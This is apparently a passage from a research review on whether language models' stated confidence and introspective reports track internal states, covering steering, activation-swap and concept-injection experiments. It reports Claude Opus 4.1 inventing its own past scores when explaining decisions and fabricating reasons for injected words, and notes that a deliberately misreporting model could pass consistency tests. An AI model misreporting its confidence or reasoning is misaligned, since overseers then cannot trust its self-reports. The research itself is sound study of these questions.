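Delegation can also be biased. Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even to one with a perfect record, and GPT-5 had the strongest preference for answering questions itself. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets. When Claude Opus 4.1 explained its decisions, it sometimes made up its own score on the earlier questions, giving 22% in one explanation and 64% in others. Those explanations are not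 evidence of an internal signal, although its delegation may still reflect one.

### Revising an answer

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. The model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and asked for a different one. The game has no cautious option. To succeed, the model has to work out how it would normally answer and then give a different answer.

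Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt changed. Ackerman measured this with a neutral prompt that told the model its earlier response had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong than when given the neutral prompt, although even the best showed only about half the possible increase. When they changed, most of them usually chose the option that had ranked second in the earlier test, so they were probably not guessing at random. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check against simpler strategies on both sets of questions.

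This game mainly tests whether a model can predict its answer, not whether it can gauge its own certainty. But models were more likely to change their answers when they had been less certain at first, so revision can also serve as a check on stated confidence. Answers given with 60% confidence should change more often than answers given with 95%. The neutral prompt works better for this check, because telling a model that it was wrong also tests how readily it defers to the user.

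### Betting and choosing the surer answer

A bet can be a stated confidence on another scale, because the model expresses it as a number even though betting looks like an action. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had models predict whether other models had answered 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. The predicting models bet between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins on each prediction at even odds. Predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for bets below 1,000.

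Bet size was clearly informative. But at even odds, a player who only wants to maximize expected winnings should bet the maximum on anything more likely than not. Models that bet small amounts on predictions with a 74% success rate were either avoiding risk or using the stake to express confidence. The models were also judging other models' answers, so the result doesn't test whether they have access to their own states.

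Comparisons avoid the number altogether. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed models two questions with their own answers and asked which they were more confident of having answered correctly. Each question took part in many such comparisons. The researchers then converted the choices into scores using methods developed for ranking players in games. In one of these, the Bradley–Terry model, a question with score s_i beats one with score s_j with probability:

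P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A question with a score of 3 should therefore beat a question with a score of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 14 question sets. They measured the accuracy of each model's most confident answers, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off. Comparisons improved this measure by an average of 3.5% over direct ratings. The gain is modest, but it suggests that direct ratings leave out some information that the model can use when comparing answers.

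Like AUROC, these comparisons depend only on how the model's answers rank by confidence, so they can't detect a rise in confidence that is equal across all answers, whether the rise is internal or only reported.

### Asking about the opposite answer

Asking a model how likely its answer is to be wrong can help to distinguish a general rise in internal confidence from a new tendency to report higher probabilities. Suppose a model used to give an answer an 80% chance of being right and now gives it 90%. If its internal confidence has risen, the probability it gives for the answer being wrong should fall from 20% to 10%. If it now adds ten points to every probability it reports, that figure should rise from 20% to 30%.

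In existing results, such pairs are often inconsistent. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and, in a separate chat, an 88% chance that it wouldn't. The 123% total would fit a policy that adds 11.5 points to each number. The same model also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas region and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Adding a constant can't produce that result, so answers may also vary randomly between chats or depend on details of the wording.

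Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found larger excesses when they asked for confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was about 198% to 315% when each option appeared to be the model's own answer, and about 135% to 243% when it appeared to come from the user. Coherent internal probabilities cannot rise for all four options at once, so the increase looks more like a reporting bias. However, the model judged each option in a separate conversation, and might have evaluated each option more favourably when that option appeared to be its own answer.

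For this test, a researcher should ask the opposite question in a separate copy of the conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 90% may subtract it from 100%. The researcher should also ask each question several times to average out random variation. The test can still mislead if the report policy raises confidence only in the model's own answers, because the model's stated probability that its answer is wrong might then fall as well.

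### Predicting many decisions from one number

If stated confidence and actions depend on the same internal estimate, the stated number should contain all the information about the outcome that the model uses when it acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this formally in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave descriptions of patients to four model configurations and asked each for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

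A model may state a 30% probability of illness for many patients, but diagnose some as ill and clear others. If those it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than those it clears, its decisions contain information that the stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the test in this way. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 4.9% for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning.

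A model can fail the test without concealing what it knows. For example, rounding a stated probability to the nearest ten points loses information that a decision might reveal. If stated numbers vary randomly between conversations, any second response will add information, so researchers should check whether a repeated rating adds as much as the decision does. Yamin and colleagues point out that the test would not catch a sufficiently sophisticated model that misreported deliberately, so passing doesn't prove that a report is honest.

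Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number could account for a wider range of responses. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game in which players have hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, simple decisions, and decisions with stated thresholds, costs or betting odds. They then inferred a single degree of belief, z, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation was:

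log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

In the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. A single stated probability recovered more than 90% of this predictive performance in the best models, but much less in weak ones. Weak models also changed their decisions when the same problem appeared in a different form, often requiring a higher probability before acting when the action was a bet. The strongest models largely avoided this and came closest to using the threshold in the prompt.

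These results are more favourable than those of Wang and colleagues, whose models ignored penalties. Newer models may be better at acting on probabilities, and judging an outside event may be easier than withholding one's own answer. Smolin and Wilder's models included GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest in any of these experiments, but the strongest models of late 2026 are newer still. Kumaran's gap may be a different size in those models, and they may not ignore penalties as the earlier ones did.

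The agreement Smolin and Wilder report across 16 prompts makes it unlikely that the model's stated probability is arbitrary, but the model could produce this agreement without access to a private state. It could be reading the patient's record consistently each time, and another model might read the record the same way. A researcher could test for something specific to the model by checking whether its stated probability predicts its own decisions better than another model's stated probability does.

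A rating and an action collected in separate conversations can disagree because the model reasoned differently each time. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about each case several times, and asked for the probability repeatedly after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probability for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Stated probabilities also generally predicted decisions better when both came after the same reasoning. To keep the reasoning the same, researchers should let the model reason once, copy the conversation, and ask for the rating in one copy and the action in the other.

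## Changing internal confidence to see what the report follows

A stated confidence can agree with a probe, repeated answers or a later decision without depending on any of them. Researchers can test for dependence in a language model by changing the suspected internal state while keeping the text the same, then checking whether the stated confidence changes too. Studies of human perception can't do this as precisely. An experimenter can give someone a heavy backpack to wear, but can't make a hill look two degrees steeper without also changing the person's beliefs about the hill or guesses about the experiment.

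Interventions on models are also limited because the activations being changed may carry the report policy as well as the evidence, so researchers still have to work out what they changed. It helps to know where in the text the change took effect and what the model had read by then.

### When the model works out its confidence

Kumaran and colleagues asked whether Gemma 3 27B evaluates an answer only when it has to give a rating, or evaluates it earlier and stores the result. They call these just-in-time computation and cached retrieval. In their main prompt, the model read the following parts in order:

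- a trivia question
- the answer it had given earlier
- a line break
- instructions to rate the answer on the ten-class scale
- the word "Confidence" and a colon, after which it wrote the rating

At each position, Gemma can use information only from that token and earlier ones, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes afterwards. If the rating depends on those activations, the model must have stored something relevant before the request.

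To find a steering direction, the researchers took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction can't simply be the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers then added this direction to the model's activations while it read 200 other questions. Steering at the line break had the largest effect in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62, while steering at the final colon had the largest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect, so the other effects are unlikely to come from a general disturbance of the model.

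Steering shows that later steps read from the line break, but it could create a signal that isn't normally there. Two further tests used the model's own activations. In patching, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, and high ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, recovered part of the original confidence. In noising, they left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an average from 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases, which partly disrupted the ratings. Neither test had an effect at the token after the line break.

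### The swap experiment

The line break might still hold a copy of the answer rather than an evaluation of it. Restoring the copy would then let the model evaluate the answer later, on request. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by moving activations between questions:

1. Choose a recipient, a question whose answer the model rated in one of the top three classes.
2. Choose a donor, a different question whose answer it rated in one of the bottom three. The questions and answers should be of similar length.
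3. Run the donor's prompt and save the activations at the line break in one layer.
4. Run the recipient's prompt, but replace its activations at the same place with the donor's. The recipient's question and answer stay in the text.
5. Compare the new rating with the recipient's original one.
6. Repeat the procedure with the same recipient and a high-confidence donor.

The last step is the control, needed because any swap brings in activations from an unrelated question, which could disrupt the rating regardless of the donor's confidence. If the line break held only the content of the answer, low-confidence and high-confidence donors should have disrupted the recipient's rating about equally.

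Low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence recipients by more than high-confidence donors did. The reverse experiment, with low-confidence recipients, raised ratings. Each experiment used 400 recipients, although the low-confidence ones came from only 221 questions. The effects peaked at layer 26 and were absent at the next token.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that stated confidence follows an internal state, because the question, the answer and the instructions all stayed the same. It is weaker evidence of what that state represents, because the researchers matched donors to recipients by length and not by topic. A donor could have passed on anything that tends to accompany high confidence, such as the fame of the person in the question.

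### How the evaluation reaches the rating

Information moves between tokens through attention, the part of each layer that reads from earlier positions. Kumaran and colleagues blocked selected attention connections and counted how often the rating changed. They used a shorter prompt, with a rating from 0 to 9 and few tokens between the line break and the final colon.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
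|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | About 10% |
| Final colon reading the token after the line break (control) | About 10% |
| Final colon reading the line break | Up to about 21%, in layers 30 to 36 |
| Line break reading the answer | About 20%, in layers 22 to 28 |

The order of the layers is consistent with information moving from the answer to the line break and then, in later layers, from the line break to the colon. But blocking the second step left about four in five ratings unchanged, so information must also travel by other routes.

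Results with the longer prompt support the same conclusion. When the researchers stopped every later token from reading the answer, about 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the line break read it, about 40% still changed. The line break therefore passes on much of the information, but later tokens also seem to use the answer directly, including some that come after the request for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway rather than the only one, which is a fair interpretation of these results.

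They also describe the evaluation as automatic, formed as the model answers, which goes slightly further than the design supports. In these tests, the model read its answer in a new prompt that began by introducing it as one the model had previously provided. When the model originally generated the answers, the confidence instructions came before them. The experiments show that Gemma evaluates an answer before reading a request to rate it, but perhaps not that it does so whenever it answers a question.

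The line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B, with mathematics and exam questions, and with ratings from 0 to 100. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching and swapping also pointed to the token after the answer, but noising that token had no clear effect, apparently because tokens in the written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

### First-order and second-order confidence

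Psychologists have long disagreed about whether confidence comes from the same evidence as the choice. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compared three accounts:

- In a first-order account, one internal signal produces both the choice and the confidence.
- In a post-decisional account, confidence uses that signal plus evidence that arrives after the choice.
- In a second-order account, confidence uses a separate but related signal, together with the fact that the person made this choice. People judge their own answer much as they would judge someone else's.

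Suppose dots on a screen drift left (−1) or right (+1), and a person's evidence is the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Someone with evidence of +0.5 answers "right". In a first-order account, their confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × 0.5)), or 73%. Confidence in this account can't fall below 50%, because evidence for "left" would have made them answer "left".

In a second-order account, the person might have a separate signal of −1, with its own independent noise. Based on that signal alone, "right" has a 12% chance of being the correct answer. But the person also knows that they answered "right", and that their answers are correct 84% of the time. Together, these give a confidence of 42%, so the person suspects a mistake. Fleming and Daw argue that this explains how people notice errors straight after making them, without feedback.

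A first-order account would treat a language model's stated confidence as a readout of the signals behind its token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues found two results against this account. Steering, patching and noising had no effect at the token just before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first token. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in confidence ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. They conclude that the model makes a second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

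The results count against a simple readout of token probabilities, but they also fit a post-decisional account, in which confidence forms after the answer and draws on extra information. The extra variation may not be useful. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71), and some of what the line break adds could be a consistent quirk in how Gemma judges answers.

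A more distinctive prediction of the second-order account is that making a choice should itself affect confidence. This offers another way to read the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models state more confidence in an option when it appears in their own turn. If a model usually chooses well, the fact that it chose an option is some evidence that the option is right. Part of the gap could then be a sensible inference from the false premise that the model chose the option, when in fact the researchers had placed it there.

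### A bias where the model writes the number

A model can store a sound evaluation of its answer and still report inflated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of inflated numbers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt that was identical except that the correct answer replaced the wrong one.

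They then selected the cases in which the correct answer made high numbers less likely, and traced the difference to specific parts of the model. In Qwen, removing the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, cut the preference for high numbers over low ones by 75% to 79%. Eight of the ten most important components were the same on all three sets of questions. Steering the top ten components at the last token reduced calibration error on one set from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama.

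Zhao and colleagues suggest that these components raise confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is right. In the notation r = f(s, q), the components would belong to the report policy f, and the evaluation at the line break would be the state s. The two sets of experiments are compatible, because a model could store a graded evaluation and then add a standard upward bias when writing the number.

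The evidence for a pure report policy is not conclusive. Activations at the last token include information from earlier positions, so the same components may also pass on a stored evaluation. The improvement in calibration is not conclusive either, since lowering every inflated number would also improve calibration. A useful further test would be to steer these components and then let the model choose whether to abstain. If they affect only the number the model writes, its decisions to abstain should stay the same.

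### Four phases of abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports an experiment that applied steering to a decision instead of a rating. It used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts and had four phases:

- **Phase 1:** GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B chose from four answers. The researchers recorded token-probability confidence, adjusted to improve its calibration, and stated confidence.
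- **Phase 2:** The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
- **Phase 3:** The researchers steered Gemma on 500 of the questions, again with five options.
- **Phase 4:** The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

In phase 2, GPT-4o withheld 56.6% of its answers. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in phase 1. Token-probability confidence from phase 1 predicted which answers it would withhold, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or features of the wording. In all four models, adding stated confidence improved the prediction further, even though stated confidence was worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

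For phase 3, the researchers ranked questions by margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They subtracted the average activations for 25 small-margin questions from the average for 25 large-margin questions, and added the resulting direction at the last token of the prompt. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

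This large effect shows that the direction can control the decision, but steering may have only made the model less inclined to abstain, not more confident in its answers.

### Dividing the effect between confidence and policy

The researchers tried to separate these possibilities with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity, or mediator. They used two. The confidence mediator is the change in the margin:

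M₁ = (best answer − abstain) with steering − (best answer − abstain) without steering

The policy mediator, M₂, measures how steering changes the way the model uses its confidence to decide whether to abstain. The researchers fitted two curves, one with steering and one without, relating the probability of the best answer to the chance of abstaining. M₂ is the gap between the curves at the probability the model gave its best answer.

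The researchers estimated how much of steering's effect on abstention passes through each mediator by multiplying steering's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on abstention. For confidence, this gave −0.55 on the log-odds scale, which is 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. For policy, it gave −0.22, or 26.2%. An effect of −0.32 passed through neither. These three effects add up to more than the total, which the researchers attribute to the logistic equation. The percentages are therefore better read as relative sizes than as shares of a whole.

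This analysis is the closest existing counterpart to separating perception from judgment. In the line example, answers alone couldn't show whether the lines looked longer or the observer had a lower criterion for calling them longer. Here the researchers changed something inside the model, then tried to measure both the evidence and the rule that turns it into a response. Taken at face value, the result would mean that steering mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its reporting rule, as if a backpack mostly changed how steep a hill looked.

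### A mediator that almost contains the outcome

The problem is with the confidence mediator. In phase 3, the software always picked Gemma's most probable option, so the model abstained exactly when the best answer's margin over the abstain option fell below zero. The mediator is the change in that margin under steering, so the original margin and the mediator are enough to calculate the steered decision for any question.

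Any intervention that changes the decision must therefore change the mediator, even if it doesn't change the model's assessment of the answers. Suppose an intervention only triples the weight of the abstain option. The first row of the table uses Gemma's average probabilities without steering, and the second is invented.

| | Best answer | Other three answers | Abstain | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
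| Before | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 | +0.12 |
| After | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

All the answers lose probability because the total has to remain 1. The best answer still has 49% of the probability that goes to answers, exactly as before. The only change is a stronger tendency to pick "abstain". Yet M₁ is −0.37, and the analysis would count this change as redistributed confidence.

In a supporting result, the probability of the best answer fell as the probability of abstaining rose across steering conditions, with a correlation of −0.89. The researchers take this as a sign of a coherent shift in confidence, but the same arithmetic applies here, since five probabilities that sum to 1 will tend to show this pattern anyway.

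The steering direction has the same problem, because the researchers built it from the margin. In the large-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the small-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups differed in both quantities, so the direction could represent confidence in the answer, a tendency to abstain, or both.

Phase 4 gives another reason for doubt. Raising the threshold made GPT-4o abstain more often, as it should. But when the researchers measured confidence in the same prompt that set the threshold, the instruction had already affected the measurement. They called this measurement "post-decisional" and used confidence from phase 1 instead. The same objection applies to the confidence mediator in phase 3, which also comes from a prompt that offered the option to abstain.

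Using phase 1 confidence avoids that problem, but the researchers measured it before giving any threshold, so it can't show whether the threshold changed the model's confidence. They conclude that the threshold changed the policy and left internal confidence essentially unchanged, because phase 1 confidence still predicted abstention at every threshold. That result shows only that the earlier confidence remained relevant.

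The 67.1% is therefore weak evidence about how steering works. Better measurements are possible:

- Divide the probability of each answer by the total for all four answers, which leaves out the abstain option. The researchers did this when comparing phases 1 and 2. If steering changes abstention but not these values, a change in policy becomes more likely.
- Apply the same steering to the phase 1 prompt, which has no abstain option, and ask for stated confidence. A direction that represents confidence should still raise or lower it.
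- Make the abstain option mean only one thing. The phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, so choosing to abstain could express a belief about the options as well as caution.

In Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4, steering also changed abstention. The problem with the direction is smaller there because the steering direction came from stated confidence collected without an abstain option. The link between confidence and abstention therefore doesn't depend on a direction built from the margin, although nobody has yet convincingly measured how much of that link is mediated by policy.

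### Answer quality or readiness to commit

Researchers also disagree about what the state just after the answer represents. Kumaran and colleagues described it as an evaluation of the answer's quality, but Kumaran, who led that work, later described it as readiness to commit to the answer.

The main evidence for readiness is that activations just after the answer predicted abstention much better than they predicted correctness, which fits the decision–truth gap. Kumaran also found that the probe directions for abstention and correctness were almost perpendicular in Gemma 4 (cosine −0.01). This is weak evidence for the same reason as in Miao and Ungar's comparison of accuracy and stated confidence.

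The steering directions for stated confidence and token probability overlapped more in Gemma 3, with a cosine of about 0.80 in the layer where abstention was easiest to predict, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4. The overlap was so large that Kumaran didn't try to steer with the part specific to stated confidence. So whatever separates high ratings from low ones in Gemma 3 largely also separates probable answers from improbable ones. Gemma 3 supplied most of the evidence for a stored state, but the best causal evidence for the commitment account comes from a different model.

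Even in Gemma 4, the results fit equally well whether the internal state reflects readiness to commit to an answer or is a poor estimate of answer quality, wrong in a repeatable way. More comparisons of how well the state predicts abstention and correctness can't settle this, because both accounts allow the same pattern.

### An experiment that would decide

The accounts make different predictions when the penalty for a mistake changes but the evidence doesn't. Wang and colleagues found that penalties didn't change stated confidence. This doesn't clearly favour the answer-quality account, because most of their models didn't abstain more either, so their readiness to commit may never have changed.

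The experiment needs a model whose activations are accessible and which abstains more when the penalty for a mistake is larger. Researchers would state the penalty before the question, keep the question and answer identical, and read the model's internal state just after the answer. In one copy of the conversation, they would then ask the model to state its confidence, and in another they would offer it the choice to abstain.

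| Change before the question | State and stated confidence if the state is answer quality | State and stated confidence if it is readiness to commit |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable passage supporting the answer | Rise | Rise |
| A larger penalty for a wrong answer | Stay the same | Fall |
| A penalty for not answering | Stay the same | Rise |

The two penalties should shift readiness in opposite directions, which helps distinguish a change in readiness from a general reaction to the word "penalty". The passage is included to test whether the measurements can detect a real change in the evidence.

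A swap would then test whether the internal state causes the change in the report. Two runs, a donor and a recipient, would have the same question and answer, but the donor's prompt would state a large penalty for mistakes and the recipient's a small one. Researchers would replace the recipient's activations at the line break with the donor's. As a control, they would repeat the swap with a donor whose prompt states the small penalty in different words.

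If the large-penalty donor lowers the recipient's stated confidence and the control doesn't, the state carries readiness to commit, because the evidence for the answer was the same throughout. If the recipient abstains more but states the same confidence, the state copied at the line break contains information about the penalty that doesn't affect the report. If neither abstention nor stated confidence changes, but a donor with the supporting passage does raise stated confidence, the state is better described as an evaluation of the answer, even if that evaluation is often wrong.

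## Testing whether a model can report a state planted by the experimenter

Swapping activations between questions can show that stated confidence follows an internal state, but researchers then have to work out what that state represents. If they plant a pattern whose meaning they already know, they can check the model's report against it. In concept injection, they add a pattern for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations, then ask whether the model notices anything unusual and, if so, what it is. This is a form of steering in which researchers measure what the model reports about itself.

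A planted pattern also leaves no trace in the text, so the model can't work out the right answer by reading. Natural states can leave such traces. In one earlier experiment, models predicted how strongly their own activations favoured a remembered fact over a false claim in the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that a simple classifier did about as well using only the numbers the model assigns to two names before it processes any context. For Llama-3-70B, the classifier's accuracy was 50% and the model's was 46%.

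### Sham trials and the inclination to say yes

Suppose a model reports an injected thought on 20 of 100 trials with an injection. This result is weak evidence on its own that the model detected the injections, because a model that answers yes to a fifth of all such questions would produce it too. Researchers therefore include sham trials, which have the same prompt but no injection.

Sham trials reveal a constant habit of saying yes, but they don't reveal one that the injection creates. Disturbing a model's activations could make it more likely to say yes to any question. The table gives invented counts of yes answers per 100 trials for three models.

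| Model | "Do you detect an injected thought?" sham → injected | "Can people breathe underwater unaided?" sham → injected |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes at random | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 |
| Says yes more when disturbed | 0 → 20 | 0 → 20 |
| Notices some injections | 0 → 20 | 0 → 0 |

The last two models have the same hits and false alarms on the first question, and therefore the same d', so only their answers to the unrelated question distinguish them.

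### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set out four criteria that a model's description of its internal state should meet:

- **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
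- **Internality:** the influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. A model that mentions bread in every sentence could infer from its own output that something is pushing it towards bread.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers the state as a state before reporting it. If an injection makes "love" the likeliest next word, a model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about its own thinking.

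Grounding is close to the working definition of a stated confidence that reflects an internal state. The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown it directly. Asking the model whether it notices an injected thought gives indirect evidence, because an impulse to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes".

### What Claude models reported

Lindsey tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. Lindsey made a pattern for each word by recording the model's activations after "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracting the average for other words. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts and asked what it detected. Another model judged whether the reply reported an injection and named the right concept before the injection had shown up in the text.

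*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The standard Claude models had no false alarms in 100 sham trials. Versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests sometimes had many false alarms, and no base model had more successes than false alarms.

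Opus 4.1 was worse at noticing random patterns than concept patterns. It noticed none until they were as large as a concept pattern at four times the usual strength, and then it noticed 9 of 100. The model also did worse when the experiment wasn't explained to it. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection, so counting yes answers would have greatly overstated the effect.

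Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to explain as a bias toward saying yes. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept during the follow-up question had no similar effect. If the injection had only disturbed the model in a general way, it should have had at least as much effect during the question, so the model seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations.

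### Do injections raise yes answers to unrelated questions?

Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Studies of open models have produced conflicting results on whether this holds more widely.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tested yes-or-no detection with 10 concepts, eight layers and five strengths, in 4,000 runs. It concluded that the apparent success came entirely from a shift towards "yes" on all yes-or-no questions. *Introspection or confusion?* found the same pattern in small models and offers an explanation. A model that firmly answers "no" starts with very negative log-odds for "yes". Whatever the question, a strong disturbance pulls the log-odds towards zero, where the two answers are equally likely.

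The choice of control question matters because an absurd question can appear unaffected even when the injection shifts it as much as the question about injected thoughts. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. If the absurd question starts at −10, its probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, which nobody would notice. If the question about injected thoughts starts at −3, its probability rises from 5% to 50%.

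Results in *Latent Introspection* (2026) fit this concern. Injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 39.1 percentage points on questions about introspection, and by less than 0.2 points on questions with an obvious answer. But the shift reached 25.8 points on questions with clear answers that the model often got wrong, and in several conditions it was larger on these questions than on the introspective ones. The paper acknowledges that its controls can't establish introspection.

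*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" and measured the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" across three layers and four injection strengths. The scores averaged −0.006 and, across settings, correlated at 0.999 with those on the other question. The paper concludes that the model has no general bias towards yes, but these numbers indicate that it does, because the injections that favoured "yes" on one question also favoured it on the other. Taken literally, a score near zero also means that the model found "yes" and "no" about equally likely, when it should have firmly rejected 1+1=3.

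Lindsey's control is reassuring but incomplete, because some of the unrelated questions may have had much firmer answers than the detection question. A better control would use unrelated questions whose log-odds of a yes answer start near those of the detection question, and would compare changes in log-odds rather than in the number of yes answers.

### Odd activations and odd prompts

Even a model with no inclination to say yes might detect only that something is odd. In Lindsey's design, "a researcher changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition with no injection, where the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept and must bring it up in every response.

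The table shows how often three models chose "injected" when their only other option was that nothing had happened.

| Model | Nothing added | Concept injected | Obsessive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The problem is clearest with Gemma, which reported an injection more than four times as often when the unusual influence was in plain text as when it was actually injected. In the first two columns alone, Gemma looks like a weaker version of Opus 4.1, with some hits and no false alarms. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also detected injections with few false alarms, and also classed obsessive prompts as injections.

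This version is somewhat unfair to the models, because a prompt that heavily emphasizes sushi does put a thought into the conversation, and "injected" was the closest answer available. So the researchers added "prompt manipulation" as a third option in another version. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows.

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
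| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

On injected trials, the model usually reported that something had happened but was almost evenly split on what. Its answers had some relation to the source, since it chose "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after an obsessive prompt. But results varied widely between concepts, and with the other wording the model performed near chance.

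The model could also read the obsessive prompt, so recognizing it required no introspection. A model that calls it "nothing" 55% of the time may not have understood the task. The experiment is good evidence that success in the two-option test can come from noticing anything unusual. It is weaker evidence about Opus 4.1, which the researchers couldn't test because outsiders have no access to its activations.

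Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found that large open models could detect an injected concept without reliably identifying it. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", and wrong guesses came earlier in the reply than right ones. Detection and identification therefore need separate scores.

### A constant answer with informative confidence

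Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, ran a broader test on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the models' activations while they worked on items from twelve standard benchmarks, then asked them whether their computation had changed and how sure they were. The changes included scaling activations, setting them to zero and replacing them. None of the changes represented a concept, so the models had nothing to name.

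None of the eight models reliably distinguished real changes from sham trials. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was 0.5007, and Ferrara calculated that any advantage over chance was below 0.0015. But all the pairs came from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and about two thirds came from Qwen, which almost always answered that nothing had changed. A constant answer guarantees an AUROC of 0.5, so adding trials makes the estimate more precise without showing more about what the model can detect. The comparison covering all eight models had only 508 pairs, and two of the models rarely gave readable answers.

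Mistral, by contrast, usually reported a change even when there was none. In the eight-model comparison, it reported one in 94.9% of its readable answers after a real change and in 89.5% after a sham. Phi-4 reported a change more often after a random disturbance (58.0%) than after the targeted one (29.5%), which suggests that its answers depended on how disruptive the change was.

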